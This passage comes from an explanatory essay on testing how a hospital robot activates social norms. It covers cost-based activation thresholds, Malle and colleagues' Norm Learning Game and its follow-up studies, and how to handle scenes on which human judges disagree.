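If the robot estimates the probability p that a norm applies, the best threshold follows directly from the costs of the two errors. Activating the norm is worthwhile when p is greater than:

cost of a false activation / (cost of a false activation + cost of a missed norm)

Most activation values aren't probabilities, so the designer has to use the marked scenes instead. Suppose that the robot replays 200 random scenes and that "speak softly" applies in 40 of them. With invented error counts for four thresholds, the total costs are:

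| Threshold | Missed | Falsely active | Total if a miss costs 4 and a false activation 1 | Total if both cost 1 | Total if a miss costs 1 and a false activation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 20 | **20** |
| 0.6 | 8 | 8 | 40 | **16** | 40 |
| 0.45 | 2 | 28 | **36** | 30 | 114 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 352 |

The robot makes the same errors in every column, but the best threshold ranges from 0.45 to 0.9. If waking a patient is four times as bad as whispering needlessly, the designer should choose 0.45. If a ban could stop a rescue, activating it falsely may be the worse error, which favours a high threshold. Few designers will have enough data to set 500 thresholds, but they can group norms whose errors are similarly harmful. The limit of 0.5 that Malle and colleagues mention in their 2020 methodology can't serve as an activation threshold because it concerns deontic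 force.

The best threshold also depends on the mix of test scenes. If "speak softly" applied in only 20 of 200 scenes and the error rates stayed the same, the total in the first cost column would be 25 at a threshold of 0.6 and 35.5 at 0.45, so 0.6 would now be better. The designer therefore shouldn't set thresholds with the diagnostic scenes, where difficult cases are far more common than on an ordinary night. If the robot has an applicability check, the total should include only the errors that remain after the check, plus the time it takes.

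A threshold chosen to suit one set of scenes will look better on those scenes than on others. Li and colleagues test their agents both on the layout where the agents learned the norm and on a new one. Similarly, a hospital could set the threshold using recordings from some wards and test it on recordings from others.

### The Norm Learning Game

Testing can also improve the norms. In their 2020 methodology, Malle and colleagues propose a Norm Learning Game, in which a robot with a starting norm base receives a task and proposes a plan. People from the community where it will work then comment on the plan. The robot can make mistakes without hurting anyone, so people can teach it prohibitions that it would rarely learn by watching them. The methodology lists three kinds of mistake:

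| Mistake | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The robot misidentifies the context or confuses two variants of it | It thinks it is in a patient's room | The teacher names the context and may point out features that identify it |
| It activates an incomplete norm set | It collects pain medication without the chief physician's permission | The teacher adds the missing norm |
| It gives a norm the wrong deontic force | It enters through an open door before announcing itself | The teacher says which action is worse, or uses a graded term such as "forbidden" |

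The game is first played in text. A teacher tells the robot where it is, for example at the front desk, and asks it to deliver a patient's medication. The robot has a limited list of actions, and the teacher can choose only from set types of feedback. This setup makes it easier to refine the norms, but it can't test whether the robot recognises its context, because the teacher tells it where it is.

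In the virtual-reality stage, people wear headsets and watch a simulated robot move through hospital corridors and patients' rooms. They can look around and notice small changes in context, and later versions would let them correct the robot in ordinary language. The robot would also have to identify its context from the virtual scene. Because its norm sets carry over from the text game, a designer could compare its errors in the two stages to see how many come from perception. A physical robot would enter a real hospital only after it had proved reliable.

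The list doesn't include false activation as a separate mistake. One reason may be that each context in this design has its own norm set. The robot would usually activate a library norm on a ward only if it mistook the ward for a library, and correcting the context would remove the norm. But a robot with links between norms can activate the loudspeaker ban even when it has correctly identified the ward. The teacher could reduce the ban's force to 0, which would turn it into a permission, but the faulty link would remain. The teacher might not even notice the ban, because the game shows the robot's proposed actions and most tasks don't involve the loudspeaker. A better version would display the active norms and let the teacher reject any that don't apply.

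In 2020 Malle and colleagues wrote that a full test had yet to be done, and none seems to have appeared since. Chi, a co-author of the methodology, lists several follow-up studies (Chi, 2024), but judging by their titles, none is a full test. The list also includes a manuscript in preparation, "Towards a Model of Social Norm Activation."

The follow-ups test parts of the game. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, 89.5% of the teachers both instructed the robot and evaluated its proposals. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), by Hsiung and colleagues, presents an algorithm that learns from both kinds of feedback. They tested it with computer programs as teachers, in a grid of 50 coloured cells. A mix of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation gave the best compromise between reaching the goal and avoiding violations. The robot learned faster when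 teachers could tell it which rooms were acceptable instead of directing its movements within them. Hsiung and colleagues leave environments with many context-specific norms to future work, so their results don't show whether a robot would activate the right ones.

In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners* (Chi and Malle, 2024), participants spent 15 trials either teaching or supervising a virtual healthcare robot whose behaviour the experimenters controlled. Those who taught it trusted it more on additional tasks and gave themselves more credit for its improvement. Teachers' confidence therefore cannot replace counting the robot's active norms. *What Properties of Norms can we Implement in Robots?* (2023), from the same research group, argues that behaviour trees, which are branching structures that determine what a robot does next, are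 a promising way to implement norms, but it also discusses unsolved challenges.

### Scenes on which people disagree

All of these counts depend on the assumption that people agree on which norms apply. *Where Norms and References Collide* used 9 or 10 people per question and measured their agreement with κ (kappa), a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. Agreement varied between norms. Many people also chose other objects along with the one the norm favoured, so a form that allowed only one answer would have made them look more decided than they were.

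A majority vote would hide this. If six out of ten people say a norm applies, the share in the whole community could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The designer should therefore ask more people about the scenes that divide a small group. If the group stays divided, the designer should label the norm as disputed in that scene and count activating it as neither a hit nor an error. An arbitrary but workable rule is to treat a norm as disputed when 20% to 80% of people say it applies.

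Markers sometimes disagree about the facts. One may think that the patient is asleep and another that he is resting with his eyes closed, so the form should first have them record what they see. Other disagreements are between groups. If nearly all patients say that the robot must knock and nearly all nurses say that it needn't, an average of 50% describes neither group, so the designer should report the robot's results separately for each.

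Disputed cases are still useful for testing whether the robot recognises that the answer is uncertain. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask people to clarify or resolve their disagreement. The test can record whether the robot does this and whether it avoids irreversible actions while it waits. If the disputed norm could block a call for help, the hospital has to settle the dispute before the robot starts work.
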